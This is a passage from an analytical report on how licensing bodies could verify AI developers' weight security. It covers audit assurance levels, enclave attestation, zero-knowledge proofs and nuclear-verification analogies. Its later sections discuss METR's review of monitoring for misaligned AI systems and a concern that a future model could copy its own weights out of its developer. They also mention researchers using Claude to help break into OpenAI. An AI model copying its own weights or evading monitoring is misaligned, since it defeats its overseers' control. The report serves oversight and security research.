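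Developer A's refusal to send its diagrams hardly affected the odds, but the company would have much less reason to stop a vetted auditor from reading them in a secure room in its own building, so refusing that would count more against it. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without adequate justification.

### Four levels of assurance

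Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which describe how confident one can be in an audit's findings. They are easy to confuse with RAND's security levels (SLs), which describe the attackers a developer can stop. An AAL-1 audit might conclude that a company meets SL4, but that conclusion would deserve little confidence.

| Level | Length and rough cost | What the auditor can examine | What could still escape notice | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
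|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | One AI system from outside, plus the company's written statements | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months, $1 million or more | Some internals of key systems, security documents, past incidents, staff interviews | Problems in parts the auditor didn't sample, long-running concealment | Early to mid-2026 |
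| AAL-3 | Years, several million dollars a year | Any system, process or decision | Extremely sophisticated deception, compromised hardware | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, several million dollars a year | All of that, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

The 2027 dates were based on the assumption that large investments would begin soon. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

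AAL-1 would be nearly useless for weight security, because the auditor mostly takes the company's word and learns little about anything beyond one AI system. AAL-2 is more promising because it can reveal sloppy practice and basic failures of security controls, though it assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor. A rival state would not accept that assumption, but a national regulator worried about criminals might, since careless companies are probably a more common problem than lying ones. Brundage and colleagues designed AAL-4 for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China, and describe its conclusions as "treaty-grade". An international licensing body might therefore want an AAL-4 audit, though nobody could carry one out when they wrote.

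They also propose rules to keep auditors independent. The lead auditor should hold no shares directly in the company, and everyone else on the team should disclose theirs. A firm that audits a company shouldn't also sell it advice, and people who move between the two should wait before working on an audit. The rule on income is the hardest to meet, because there are so few frontier developers that a specialist firm could easily get more than 10 or 15 per cent of its fees from one client, the fraction at which an auditor's independence is in doubt in other fields.

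Brundage and colleagues would require somebody other than the audited company to pay for AAL-3 audits. A licensing body could do this by charging every applicant a fee and hiring the auditors itself, which would also stop Developer A from choosing a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues also want an oversight body that can inspect audits and withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Several governments would endorse its standards and could appoint and remove members of its board.

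### Whom rival states would accept

According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the ideal way to verify AI agreements is through a trusted third party that shares only broad findings, but it is extremely difficult to find or create one that all the major powers would trust.

The developer's own government could supply the auditor. This would expose the design least, because the company wouldn't have to show it to foreigners. A government whose leading AI company holds valuable weights also usually wants them to be secure, whereas in arms control, a government that has promised to dismantle warheads may want to cheat its inspectors. But the developer's government may also want the training run to start soon, so it could overlook a weakness that only criminals were likely to exploit, and other member states would have no way to tell.

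A panel of experts from several countries would make a lenient verdict harder to arrange, but it could also give foreign intelligence services access, as the inspections in Iraq did. If a rival state hopes to steal the weights, an expert from that state may have a reason to leave flaws out of the report. Developer A would have good grounds to refuse such a panel.

Two auditors working separately, one acceptable to each side, would make it harder for either to hide a flaw or invent one. They would also nearly double the risk of a leak, for example from an assumed 2 per cent with one auditor to almost 4 per cent with two. The developer could instead divide the documents, so that one auditor reads about the network and the other about staff and buildings. This would prevent either from leaking the whole design, but neither would see how an attacker might reach the weights by combining a bribed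 guard with a forgotten server.

For SL3, these arrangements could probably produce an auditor whom most states would tolerate, since no government gains much when a crime syndicate steals a dangerous model. The two sides might each strike names from a list of experts from third countries. For SL4 and SL5, the auditor may need the approval of states that the defences are meant to stop, and changing who sits on the panel doesn't remove that conflict. Brundage and colleagues, who mostly had Western countries in mind, leave open the political problems of auditing in China.

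### Hardware attestation, step by step

Hardware attestation, a signed report from a processor about the software it is running, can replace part of an auditor's work. It depends on an enclave, a sealed part of the computer that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read it.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use enclaves to test an AI model when the developer won't reveal the weights and the auditor won't reveal the test. Their method works like this:

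1. The enclave starts from a software image that anyone can inspect. The chip measures the image and the firmware by computing a hash of each, a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes.
2. The enclave creates a new pair of keys, one public and one secret.
3. The chip signs the measurements and the public key, using another secret key that nobody can extract from the hardware.
4. The developer and the auditor each compare the measurements with those of the published software, then check the signature with the chip vendor's public key.
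5. If both checks succeed, the developer encrypts the weights and the auditor encrypts the test, so that only this enclave can open them.
6. The enclave runs the test and produces a single overall result. The chip signs a statement linking that result to the hashes of the model and the test, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.

At the end, everyone knows which model got which result on which test, but the two sides have not shown each other anything.

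For weight security, the same method could establish that only approved software can open the weights. Developer A would store the weights in encrypted form, and a key server would release the key only to machines that attest to running the approved version. If an angry engineer added a function for exporting weights, the software's hash would change and the server would withhold the key. The key server would also have to run in an enclave, or the engineer could change its software instead. The reviewer would receive a list of hashes, which would be of almost no use to a thief.

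Somebody still has to decide which software to approve, because a hash identifies a program but the program may have a flaw that lets an intruder copy the weights. The human auditor could read the code once in the secure room and sign its hash. The hardware would then show that the servers were still running the same code months later.

Without such a link, people can keep relying on an audit finding after the system it describes has changed. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, examined a label that OpenAI supplies to identify the configuration behind each answer from its models. In 69,600 observations over two months, none of the six model names they checked referred to a configuration stable enough for an audit finding to keep applying to that name. They suggest attestation as one remedy. It would burden Developer A, because with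 weekly software updates the auditor would have to approve 52 new versions each year.

The prototype by Schnabl and colleagues ran a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on ordinary processors and produced about two tokens a second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip without an enclave. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of 12 cents. The researchers thought that a finished version on suitable graphics chips might cost as little as five times as much as unprotected computing. Frontier training runs use thousands of chips working together, but the researchers noted that the protection didn't yet extend across several chips.

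Companies have since used enclaves with a real product. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (August 2026) announced that outside evaluators had tested one of Google's Gemini models without seeing its weights, and that Google hadn't seen their questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the evaluators as AVERI, an American auditing institute, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. An earlier trial by Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute in 2024 used only public material. The Gemini pilot tested the model's answers, but a similar enclave could run an agreed program over a developer's configurations and logs and report only whether they pass.

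A test run in a secure enclave would still depend on trusting the company that made the chip. Researchers have broken enclaves by measuring side effects of a computation, such as its timing, and by tricking the hardware about where data sits in memory. The vendor can also be a political problem, since Amazon, Intel, AMD and Nvidia, whose technology Schnabl and colleagues discuss, are all American. One could run the same test on several vendors' chips and let each state choose which report to believe, but then a single broken enclave could leak the secrets, just as either of two human auditors could.

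### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing what makes it true. Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain the idea with marbles in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. Alice has two bags and wants to show Bob that they contain equal numbers of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair. If the two buckets now hold equal numbers, so did the bags, but Bob can't work out how many marbles came from a bag because he doesn't know how many were already in the buckets.

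Suppose Alice's bags actually hold 40 and 50 marbles. To fool Bob, she needs a pair of buckets that differ by ten in the other direction, and he must happen to leave that pair uncounted. Her chance of fooling him is 1 in 10, and it falls to 1 in 1,000 if they repeat the procedure three times.

Digital versions use cryptography instead of buckets. One could help with records of two-person approval, where replacing names with codes protects the approvers' identities but leaves the reviewer unable to tell whether two codes belong to different people. Developer A can already commit to its log by sending the reviewer a fingerprint of each entry on the day it is made. It could then prove that the entry behind every fingerprint contains valid digital signatures from two different employees on the approved list. The reviewer would learn that this was true of all 500 accesses in the year (an assumed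 number) without seeing any names.

Unlike an enclave, such a proof doesn't require trust in a chip vendor or an auditor, but it takes a lot of computing. Brundage and colleagues think the technique needs more research before anyone can use it at scale, and Schnabl and colleagues describe one system for proving what an AI model computed as orders of magnitude slower than their own approach. Checking a thousand signatures is a far smaller task than proving what a model computed, so a proof about the approval log may be practical much sooner.

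### The copy that nobody mentioned

Both techniques prove only the claims they were set up to prove. If all 100 machines in Developer A's cluster attest to running approved software, the reviewer still knows nothing about an old backup disk in a cupboard, because the disk doesn't attest to anything. A proof about the approval log doesn't cover a thief who bypassed the approval system, and both signatures can be genuine even if one of the signers took a bribe. A human auditor has the same difficulty but can notice the cupboard and ask what is in it.

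Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem, and one of their examples is somebody carrying weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. A small action that leaves hardly any trace can undo everything else the auditor has verified. Among other remedies, they propose records of how a company uses all its computing power, which can help reveal a secret training run. Such records would not reveal a stolen copy, because storing it takes no computing power and the thief would run it somewhere else.

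A licence offers a better chance because the reviewer decides before training starts, when no copy of the new weights exists. If Developer A encrypted the weights from the first saved version onwards, and only attested machines ever held the key, a stolen disk would contain a useless file. The reviewer would then have to rule out other copies of the key rather than of the weights. But this would require enclaves that work across a whole training cluster and withstand the attackers named in the licence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) doubts that hardware security is robust enough yet for checks between states.

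The same work points out that whistleblower programmes could offer some assurance with little preparation. They suit this problem well, because an engineer may know about the disk in the cupboard even if no log records it. Brundage and colleagues suggest rewards for reports of theft as part of AAL-4, but a licensing body could offer them before the rest of AAL-4 is in place.

### How arms control has tried to hide the design

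Nuclear disarmament has an older version of the same difficulty. An inspector needs to know that an object is a real warhead before it is dismantled, but its owner can't let the inspector learn how to build one.

The traditional answer is an information barrier. A detector measures the warhead, a computer in a sealed box analyses the data, and the inspector sees only a green or red light. The owner needs to be sure the box doesn't leak the measurements, and the inspector needs to be sure the owner hasn't rigged the light. An enclave that reports whether Developer A's configurations pass a test is a digital information barrier, and both sides would have the same worries about it.

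In one version, the box checks agreed attributes, such as whether the object contains more than a minimum mass of plutonium. Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such a system between 1996 and 2002. Glaser and colleagues point out that once the parties agree on the thresholds, the owner knows exactly what cheating would go unnoticed. A developer could likewise use a list of provable security properties to find out which parts of its security it can neglect without being noticed.

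The alternative is to compare the object with a template, a warhead that everyone already accepts as real. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to do this without ever recording the secret. Suppose the two sides agree that every detector should finish with a count of 1,000, and that a real warhead would let 300 neutrons register at one spot. Before the inspection, the owner secretly loads the detector for that spot with a count of 700, and loads the others with whatever counts they need to reach 1,000. If the object is real, every detector finishes at 1,000, and the inspector sees a flat pattern that contains no information about the warhead. A fake that let through 400 neutrons at that spot would produce a count of 1,100. To stop the owner from preparing detectors that match a fake, the inspector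 decides at random which set of preloaded detectors to use with the template and which to use with the other objects.

The 2014 results were calculations, but Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested the method on blocks of aluminium and steel hidden under a hood. They confirmed matching arrangements without revealing them and could reject ones that differed significantly. They calculated that with ten objects and a test that misses a mismatch one time in ten, the owner's best cheating strategy would succeed 19 per cent of the time in a single round, and further rounds would reduce that chance. The secrecy holds only if the owner is honest, because a fake leaves some of its own features in the final pattern, which may discourage cheating.

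The most recent test used an information barrier again, but without a computer. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) argue in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* that nobody can rule out hidden functions in a modern chip, which has millions of parts too small for X-rays to show. They built a circuit from about 500 ordinary components, each around a centimetre in size, only 15 of which carry the sensitive signal. The circuit distinguished highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium by six standard errors, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The team hasn't yet tested plutonium, realistic shapes, or fakes that copy the material but change the shape.

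No state has yet tried to confirm the dismantling of warheads under an agreement with another party, according to Kowitt and colleagues. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. A Chinese institute published its own zero-knowledge scheme in 2025, so there is at least some shared technical interest. AI regulators can draw on decades of careful design from this field, but no treaty has used that work to confirm that warheads were dismantled.

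Much of the design doesn't carry over either. The template method needs one genuine warhead to compare the others with, and *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) treats how to establish one as an open question. The problem is worse for weight security, because no AI company is known to be secure enough to serve as the template. A company's network also changes more between inspections than a warhead does. Kowitt and colleagues could avoid complicated chips because 500 simple components were enough to count neutrons. AI regulators can't avoid them, because components that simple can't read a developer's configurations.

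Their method for trusting equipment is easier to adopt. The inspectors bring several copies of a device, and the owner takes apart all but two. If the inspectors had tampered with two out of ten, the chance that those two were the ones left intact would be 1 in 45. In the same way, a licensing body could supply the devices that limit outgoing data from Developer A's cluster. This would work only if the engineers who opened the other eight could recognise a tampered chip, so it suits simple devices best.

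### What a verdict would be worth

Suppose an independent auditor reads Developer A's design in the secure room, and would give a favourable verdict to 90 per cent of companies that meet SL3 and 20 per cent of those that don't. A favourable verdict then has a likelihood ratio of 4.5 and raises the probability that Developer A meets SL3 from 40 to 75 per cent. No document in Developer A's file raises it as much, and a pass on the reviewer's own six-week test raised it only to 68 per cent. An unfavourable verdict would cut the probability to 8 per cent.

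Approval needs a combined ratio of 13.5. Favourable verdicts from two fully independent auditors would give about 20, which is enough. But both would rely on documents and engineers the developer provided, so a weak company that misled one might well mislead the other. If 70 per cent of the weak companies that got past the first auditor also got past the second (another assumed figure), the ratio would be only 5.8 and the probability 79 per cent.

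Combining one auditor with the reviewer's own test looks better, because the two ratios, 4.5 and 3.2, multiply to 14.4, just over the bar. Multiplying them is fair only if the auditor signs the verdict before learning the test result. The reviewer couldn't also count the SOC 3 report and the metrics, because the auditor would already have seen the records behind them.

The reviewer might also ask the auditor whether Developer A would stop a leading state. Assume that the auditor would say yes for 60 per cent of companies that could stop one and 30 per cent of those that couldn't, since no auditor can check for flaws that only an intelligence agency knows about. The ratio is 2, so a yes raises the probability from 10 to 18 per cent. Approval against such an attacker needs a combined ratio of 81, which would take seven independent yes verdicts and require showing the design to seven auditors.

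## Ratings of AI companies made with and without inside access

Several people and organisations have judged the security of AI developers, most of them without seeing the security design. Their judgements give some idea of how much a reviewer can learn without the design, and of what changes with inside access.

### At or just below SL3

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Faisal attributes the rating to two unnamed people. Georgakopoulos (2026), in *Σοβαρά κενά κυβερνοασφάλειας στα μοντέλα AI των OpenAI και Anthropic*, describes them as people who knew the results, though they may not have seen the evidence. These accounts give the rating but not the scope, method or reasons that Brundage and colleagues would expect in an auditor's summary. Reuters could not verify the story.

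It isn't clear who carried out the reviews. Anthropic reportedly named RAND, but EconoTimes credits RAND only with writing the standards that the reviewers applied.

A rating of "at or just below" SL3 would also be too vague for a licence, because a body that required SL3 would approve a company at that level and refuse one just below it. Readers can easily miss this distinction. For example, the summary of *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both companies below level 3, but the wording in the article itself is "at or below".

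Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security practices, was more definite, telling the newspaper that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". A named expert's statement is better evidence than an unnamed one's, though she may have been relying on the same reviews. attacksurfaceai separately judged frontier companies to be broadly at SL3.

EconoTimes points out that the rating applies to companies, not particular models. A developer may keep its newest weights on a much safer cluster than its older weights, or on a new cluster where half the controls aren't working yet. A licensing body has to judge the cluster that will hold the new weights, and a company-wide rating could overstate or understate that cluster's security.

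### Whether the missing access matters

Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the reviews. According to Faisal, the company replied that RAND had done the reviews without access to Anthropic's internal systems. How much that lack of access matters depends on the attacker.

Whether a rater had inside access hardly matters when judging security against leading states. Anthropic, which has complete access to its own systems, says these states' more advanced attacks are out of scope. A reviewer who disregarded RAND's work would still conclude that Anthropic doesn't claim to stop such a state.

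The objection is only a little stronger for disloyal employees. Anthropic's published scope excludes sophisticated insiders, including some people SL3 covers, so it fits a rating of "just below" better than "at".

The objection is strongest for ratings of security against criminals, whom Anthropic does claim to keep out. An outsider might notice that many employees work near the weights and not know about a control that makes this harmless. But an outsider might also rate the company too generously because they can't see forgotten servers or unanswered alarms. Anthropic's reply shows that the rating is uncertain, but it doesn't show that it is too low.

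Suppose a rater without inside access places Developer A just below SL3. Assume such a rater would give this rating to 70 per cent of companies that fall short of SL3 and, because the rater can't see all their controls, to 40 per cent of companies that meet it. The rating then has a likelihood ratio of 0.57 for the claim that Developer A meets SL3, and the reviewer's probability falls from 40 to 28 per cent. If access cut the mistaken ratings from 40 to 10 per cent, the same rating would reduce the probability to 9 per cent. A rating made without access should therefore still count against a company, though the company can fairly complain that the rater didn't look inside.

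The ratings also affect Developer A, because its starting probability of 40 per cent was partly based on them. At 40 per cent, its evidence needs a combined ratio of 13.5 for approval. If the ratings are too harsh and the right figure is 50 per cent, the required ratio falls to 9. If they are too generous and the right figure is 30 per cent, it rises to 21.

Access to information about threats matters as well as access to the company. According to Mehta, Rosen argued that AI companies would benefit from classified assessments of the threats they face. A developer's own staff may know every control and still underestimate a foreign intelligence agency, while a former official may understand the agency but not the controls. To judge claims about security against states, a good rater would need to understand both.

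Rosen recommended isolating systems from outside networks, tightening controls on suppliers and letting fewer employees see sensitive information, all of which could slow the development of new models. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought the companies could do much more and should be required to. Because these measures could slow its work, a developer has an incentive to dispute a poor rating whether or not the rating is correct, so its objection is weak evidence that the rating is wrong.

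### Who counts as an insider

Before these ratings, a dispute on the forum LessWrong had shown how much an outsider can infer from published text alone. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that a developer's weights are no more secure than the companies whose computers hold them. The RSP is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which commits it to safeguards.

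Habryka argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy. Version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025, promised strong protection against most attackers, including "corporate espionage teams". Anthropic runs its models in data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it. If a senior executive at one of those companies approved a theft, that company's spies would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines, and Habryka doubted that Anthropic could stop them.

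Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied in the comments that the company also applied its ASL-3 protections in cloud environments and had made no exceptions, but that he couldn't discuss particular partnerships. Habryka then asked whether Clinton was confident that none of the providers could extract the weights, even with an executive's backing. Clinton replied briefly by email that the May 2025 update had addressed the concern by excluding sophisticated insiders.

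This shifted the argument to the meaning of "insider". Habryka and everyone he had asked took it to mean people who work for Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, citing a definition from CISA, took it to include people at partner companies with authorised access. Habryka estimated that the broader reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the company's promise, rather than the 50 to 100 he had expected. Karnofsky didn't believe that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to weights.

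The policy refers to access to "systems that process model weights", which fits neither man's reading well. A data-centre technician may have such access without permission to read the weights. Karnofsky, an employee of the company, had assumed the phrase meant authorised access to the weights themselves. After asking around, he still wasn't sure why it was worded differently, so his inside knowledge didn't settle what the company had promised to outsiders.

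They also disagreed about whether the attack was realistic. Habryka gave a 50 per cent chance that at least one of the three providers had a team capable of it, and about a 6 per cent chance that any of them would think an attempt worthwhile within a year. He imagined a company with 30 per cent of its share price dependent on having the best model. If stealing a rival's weights raised the chance of having the best model by 10 percentage points, the theft would be worth 3 per cent of the company's value on average. With a 10 per cent chance of getting caught, the theft would be worthwhile if exposure cost the company less than 30 per cent of its value.

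Max Hodak replied to Habryka on Twitter that the theft would be a felony, that executives would go to prison, and that no board would treat it as an expected-value calculation. Habryka answered that Volkswagen's managers had committed fraud over diesel emissions with less to gain. Karnofsky thought the threat added little to the risks he cared about at that stage, which came mainly from individuals and small terrorist groups.

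Hodak is probably right that such a theft is unlikely, but a claim to SL3 allows only a small chance of theft. If we assume that every attempt in Habryka's 6 per cent was aimed at Developer A and that half of them succeeded, the chance of a theft would be about 6 per cent over two years. That alone exceeds the 5 per cent that Developer A's claim allows for all routes together.

The dispute couldn't settle whether somebody standing next to the machine could copy the weights in a usable form. If the weights stay encrypted whenever they leave a sealed enclave, physical access may be of very little use. If they don't, Habryka has a strong case. Karnofsky guessed that people without authorised access would find it quite difficult to take the weights. His impression was that Anthropic met its standard, but he said he didn't know all the details of how it had checked its partners' controls.

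An auditor in the secure room could determine whether the weights are protected by reading how the servers handle encryption keys. The auditor could then report the answer to a licensing body in one line, and a "yes" would tell a thief almost nothing useful. If a company says nothing publicly about this protection, its silence is weak evidence either way.

The outcome was still useful, as Karnofsky promised to argue for a clearer policy. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the next major version requires protection against insider threats and recommends that the whole industry protect itself against insiders, including the chief executive. But Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put sophisticated insiders out of scope, so a reviewer who read only the policy might wrongly think the gap had closed.

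### A grade for the whole company

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, grades companies on a much wider range of topics, using public documents and a survey of the companies. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and ranked it first in five of the six domains. OpenAI led the sixth, risk assessment, because it tested its models more broadly and worked with a range of outside testers. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral all failed, with Mistral in last place.

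Anthropic could therefore come first in July and still be just below SL3 in December. The index compares companies with one another on several kinds of safety work, while RAND's scale compares a company's defences with an attacker's abilities. If all the companies have weak security, even the best of them may be unable to stop a crime syndicate. Mowshowitz (2026) similarly writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still not be good enough.

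The grade also depends on how much a company publishes. The institute cites Anthropic's relatively strong transparency as one reason the company leads. Two companies with identical defences could receive different grades if only one described them publicly, and a developer that withheld details for good security reasons could lose marks. Survey answers fill some of the gaps, but they are self-reported.

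An overall grade of this kind probably has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for a reviewer of weight security. If, for example, 60 per cent of companies that meet SL3 and 50 per cent of those that don't would get a good grade, the ratio is 1.2, and a good grade would raise the probability that Developer A meets SL3 from 40 to 44 per cent. A failing grade might be more informative, since a company that neglects most kinds of safety work is unlikely to have secured its weights well. The index is better suited to its purpose of letting the public compare companies and put pressure on the worst.

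### What METR learned from the withheld text

METR's reviewers have had more access than the other judges here. For their October 2026 review of Anthropic's August risk report, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes had the internal version, and the company answered questions in writing. They reviewed the part on misalignment, meaning AI systems that act on aims their developer didn't intend. The review covered how Anthropic tests and monitors its own AI systems, not how it protects weights from theft, so it is relevant only as an example of how access can affect a review.

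Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but unlike Anthropic, it attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. It also thought that Anthropic's report fell far short of what would be needed to rule out misalignment confidently, and it wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect an increase in risk.

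The difference in reasons matters because the models will become more capable. Similarly, a clean incident record is weaker evidence of security once a new model attracts more skilled thieves. A reviewer who received only the word "low" from METR would not have known about this difference.

Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is the clearest known case of inside access changing a judgement about a frontier developer. But if readers discount correctly for what they can't see, access should on average raise their opinion about as much as it lowers it. Anthropic's reply about RAND implies that its unseen defences are better than outsiders assume. Both this and METR's view could be true, since they concern different safeguards.

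Mowshowitz, who read the public version of the same August report without inside access, agreed on his blog, thezvi, that the overall risk should count as low. But his favourable view of the report depended on Anthropic not having silently left out the worst, and he found several of its supporting claims hard to evaluate as an outsider. He was also unconvinced that Anthropic could reliably stop a future model from copying its own weights out of the company, and wanted better arguments.

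METR and Mowshowitz reached the same overall conclusion from different evidence. Both doubted the monitoring, but METR could support its doubts with examples. METR's assessment would be more useful to a licensing body, which could use it to tell the developer which weakness to repair without making the details public.

Access has also changed what Anthropic publishes. Anthropic said it redacted text from its 2025 pilot report if the text would directly increase the risk of misuse, or if it was commercially sensitive and publishing it would bring too little public benefit. It completed the main draft on 20 August 2025, sent it to its reviewers, and made some further edits in response to their comments. People who never saw the withheld text could therefore still benefit from METR's access to it.

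METR's access had limits too. The August report covered events up to 15 July, so the company's systems could have changed in the more than three months before METR's review came out. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold Anthropic to its mission, had the power to request an outside review, but thezvi noted in his commentary that it hadn't done so. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has sections on how outside reviewers are chosen and on when and how much access they get. A licensing body would want to decide those things itself, for the same reason it would want to choose the penetration testers.

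### Why outsiders refute more easily than they confirm

Herley's point that observations can refute a claim of security but never prove it applies especially to outsiders, who can examine fewer of the routes. Suppose that a developer must close 30 routes, and that a weak developer has left exactly one open, which is equally likely to be any of the 30. An outsider who can examine five routes has a one in six chance of finding the open one and refuting the claim to SL3. He is therefore 1.2 times as likely to find nothing at a secure company as at a weak one (1 divided by 5/6), so finding nothing raises the probability that Developer A meets SL3 from 40 to only 44 per cent.

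An assessor with inside access might examine 25 of the 30 routes. A weak company would then get a clean result only one time in six, so the ratio is 6 and the probability rises to 80 per cent. The outsider's clean result is stronger evidence if weak companies tend to be weak in several places. With three open routes instead of one, the ratio would be about 1.8 and the probability would rise to 54 per cent.

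The calculation assumes that the outsider is right about the open route. Often the outsider only suspects one, as Habryka did with the data centres, and a control he can't see may close it. Outside evidence largely avoids this weakness when it is an admission by the developer, such as Anthropic's statement that some attackers are out of scope, or a successful attack.

CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) covers an attack of that kind, in which researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude. Learning about OpenAI's hidden controls couldn't change the fact that they got in. The break-in refutes any claim that a handful of people couldn't enter the company's systems, but it doesn't refute a claim to SL3, because entering a system is not the same as taking the weights.

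If we assume that outsiders would manage such a break-in at 20 per cent of companies that meet SL3 and 50 per cent of those that don't, news of one at Developer A would cut the probability that it meets SL3 from 40 to 21 per cent. A year without such news would be much weaker evidence in its favour. Even if researchers had tried equally hard everywhere, such a year would be only 1.6 times as likely at a company that meets SL3 as at one that doesn't.

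More access would have settled a different question in each case.

| Judgement | Evidence the judges had | What more access could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings reported by the *Financial Times* | No access to Anthropic's internal systems, by the company's account | Whether unseen controls would stop a crime syndicate |
| Habryka on Anthropic's policy | Published policy, replies from two employees | Whether data-centre staff could copy usable weights |
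| Future of Life Institute's index | Public documents and a survey | Whether companies do what they describe |
| thezvi on the August report | The public version | Whether the withheld text contains worse problems |
| METR on the August report | Withheld passages and written answers | Whether Anthropic's answers match its systems |
| Hacktron's attack on OpenAI | Its own success in breaking in | How many barriers remained before the weights |

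Even METR relied partly on what Anthropic told it. Written answers can be honest but wrong, as in the case of the missing bioweapon filters, so a reviewer of weight security would want at least a sample of the answers checked against logs and configurations.

Six judgements are too few to measure the value of inside access. Five of them concern Anthropic, partly because it publishes more for outsiders to assess, and a more secretive company might look quite different from inside. The level of access also varied with the subject. METR saw withheld text about AI monitoring, while the people who rated weight security apparently saw much less. There appears to be no published case of two groups rating the same company's weight security, one with inside access and one without.

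A licensing body could create such cases. It could have one panel judge its first applicants from outcome evidence alone and another judge them after reading the design in the secure room, and keep the panels apart until both had signed their verdicts. If they disagreed often, the body would know it couldn't rely on results. If they agreed about all of the first ten applicants, that would be encouraging but not conclusive, because panels that disagree a quarter of the time would still agree on ten in a row about 6 per cent of the time. The body would also have to check which panel had approved the applicant in each disagreement, since a wrong approval is worse than a wrong rejection.
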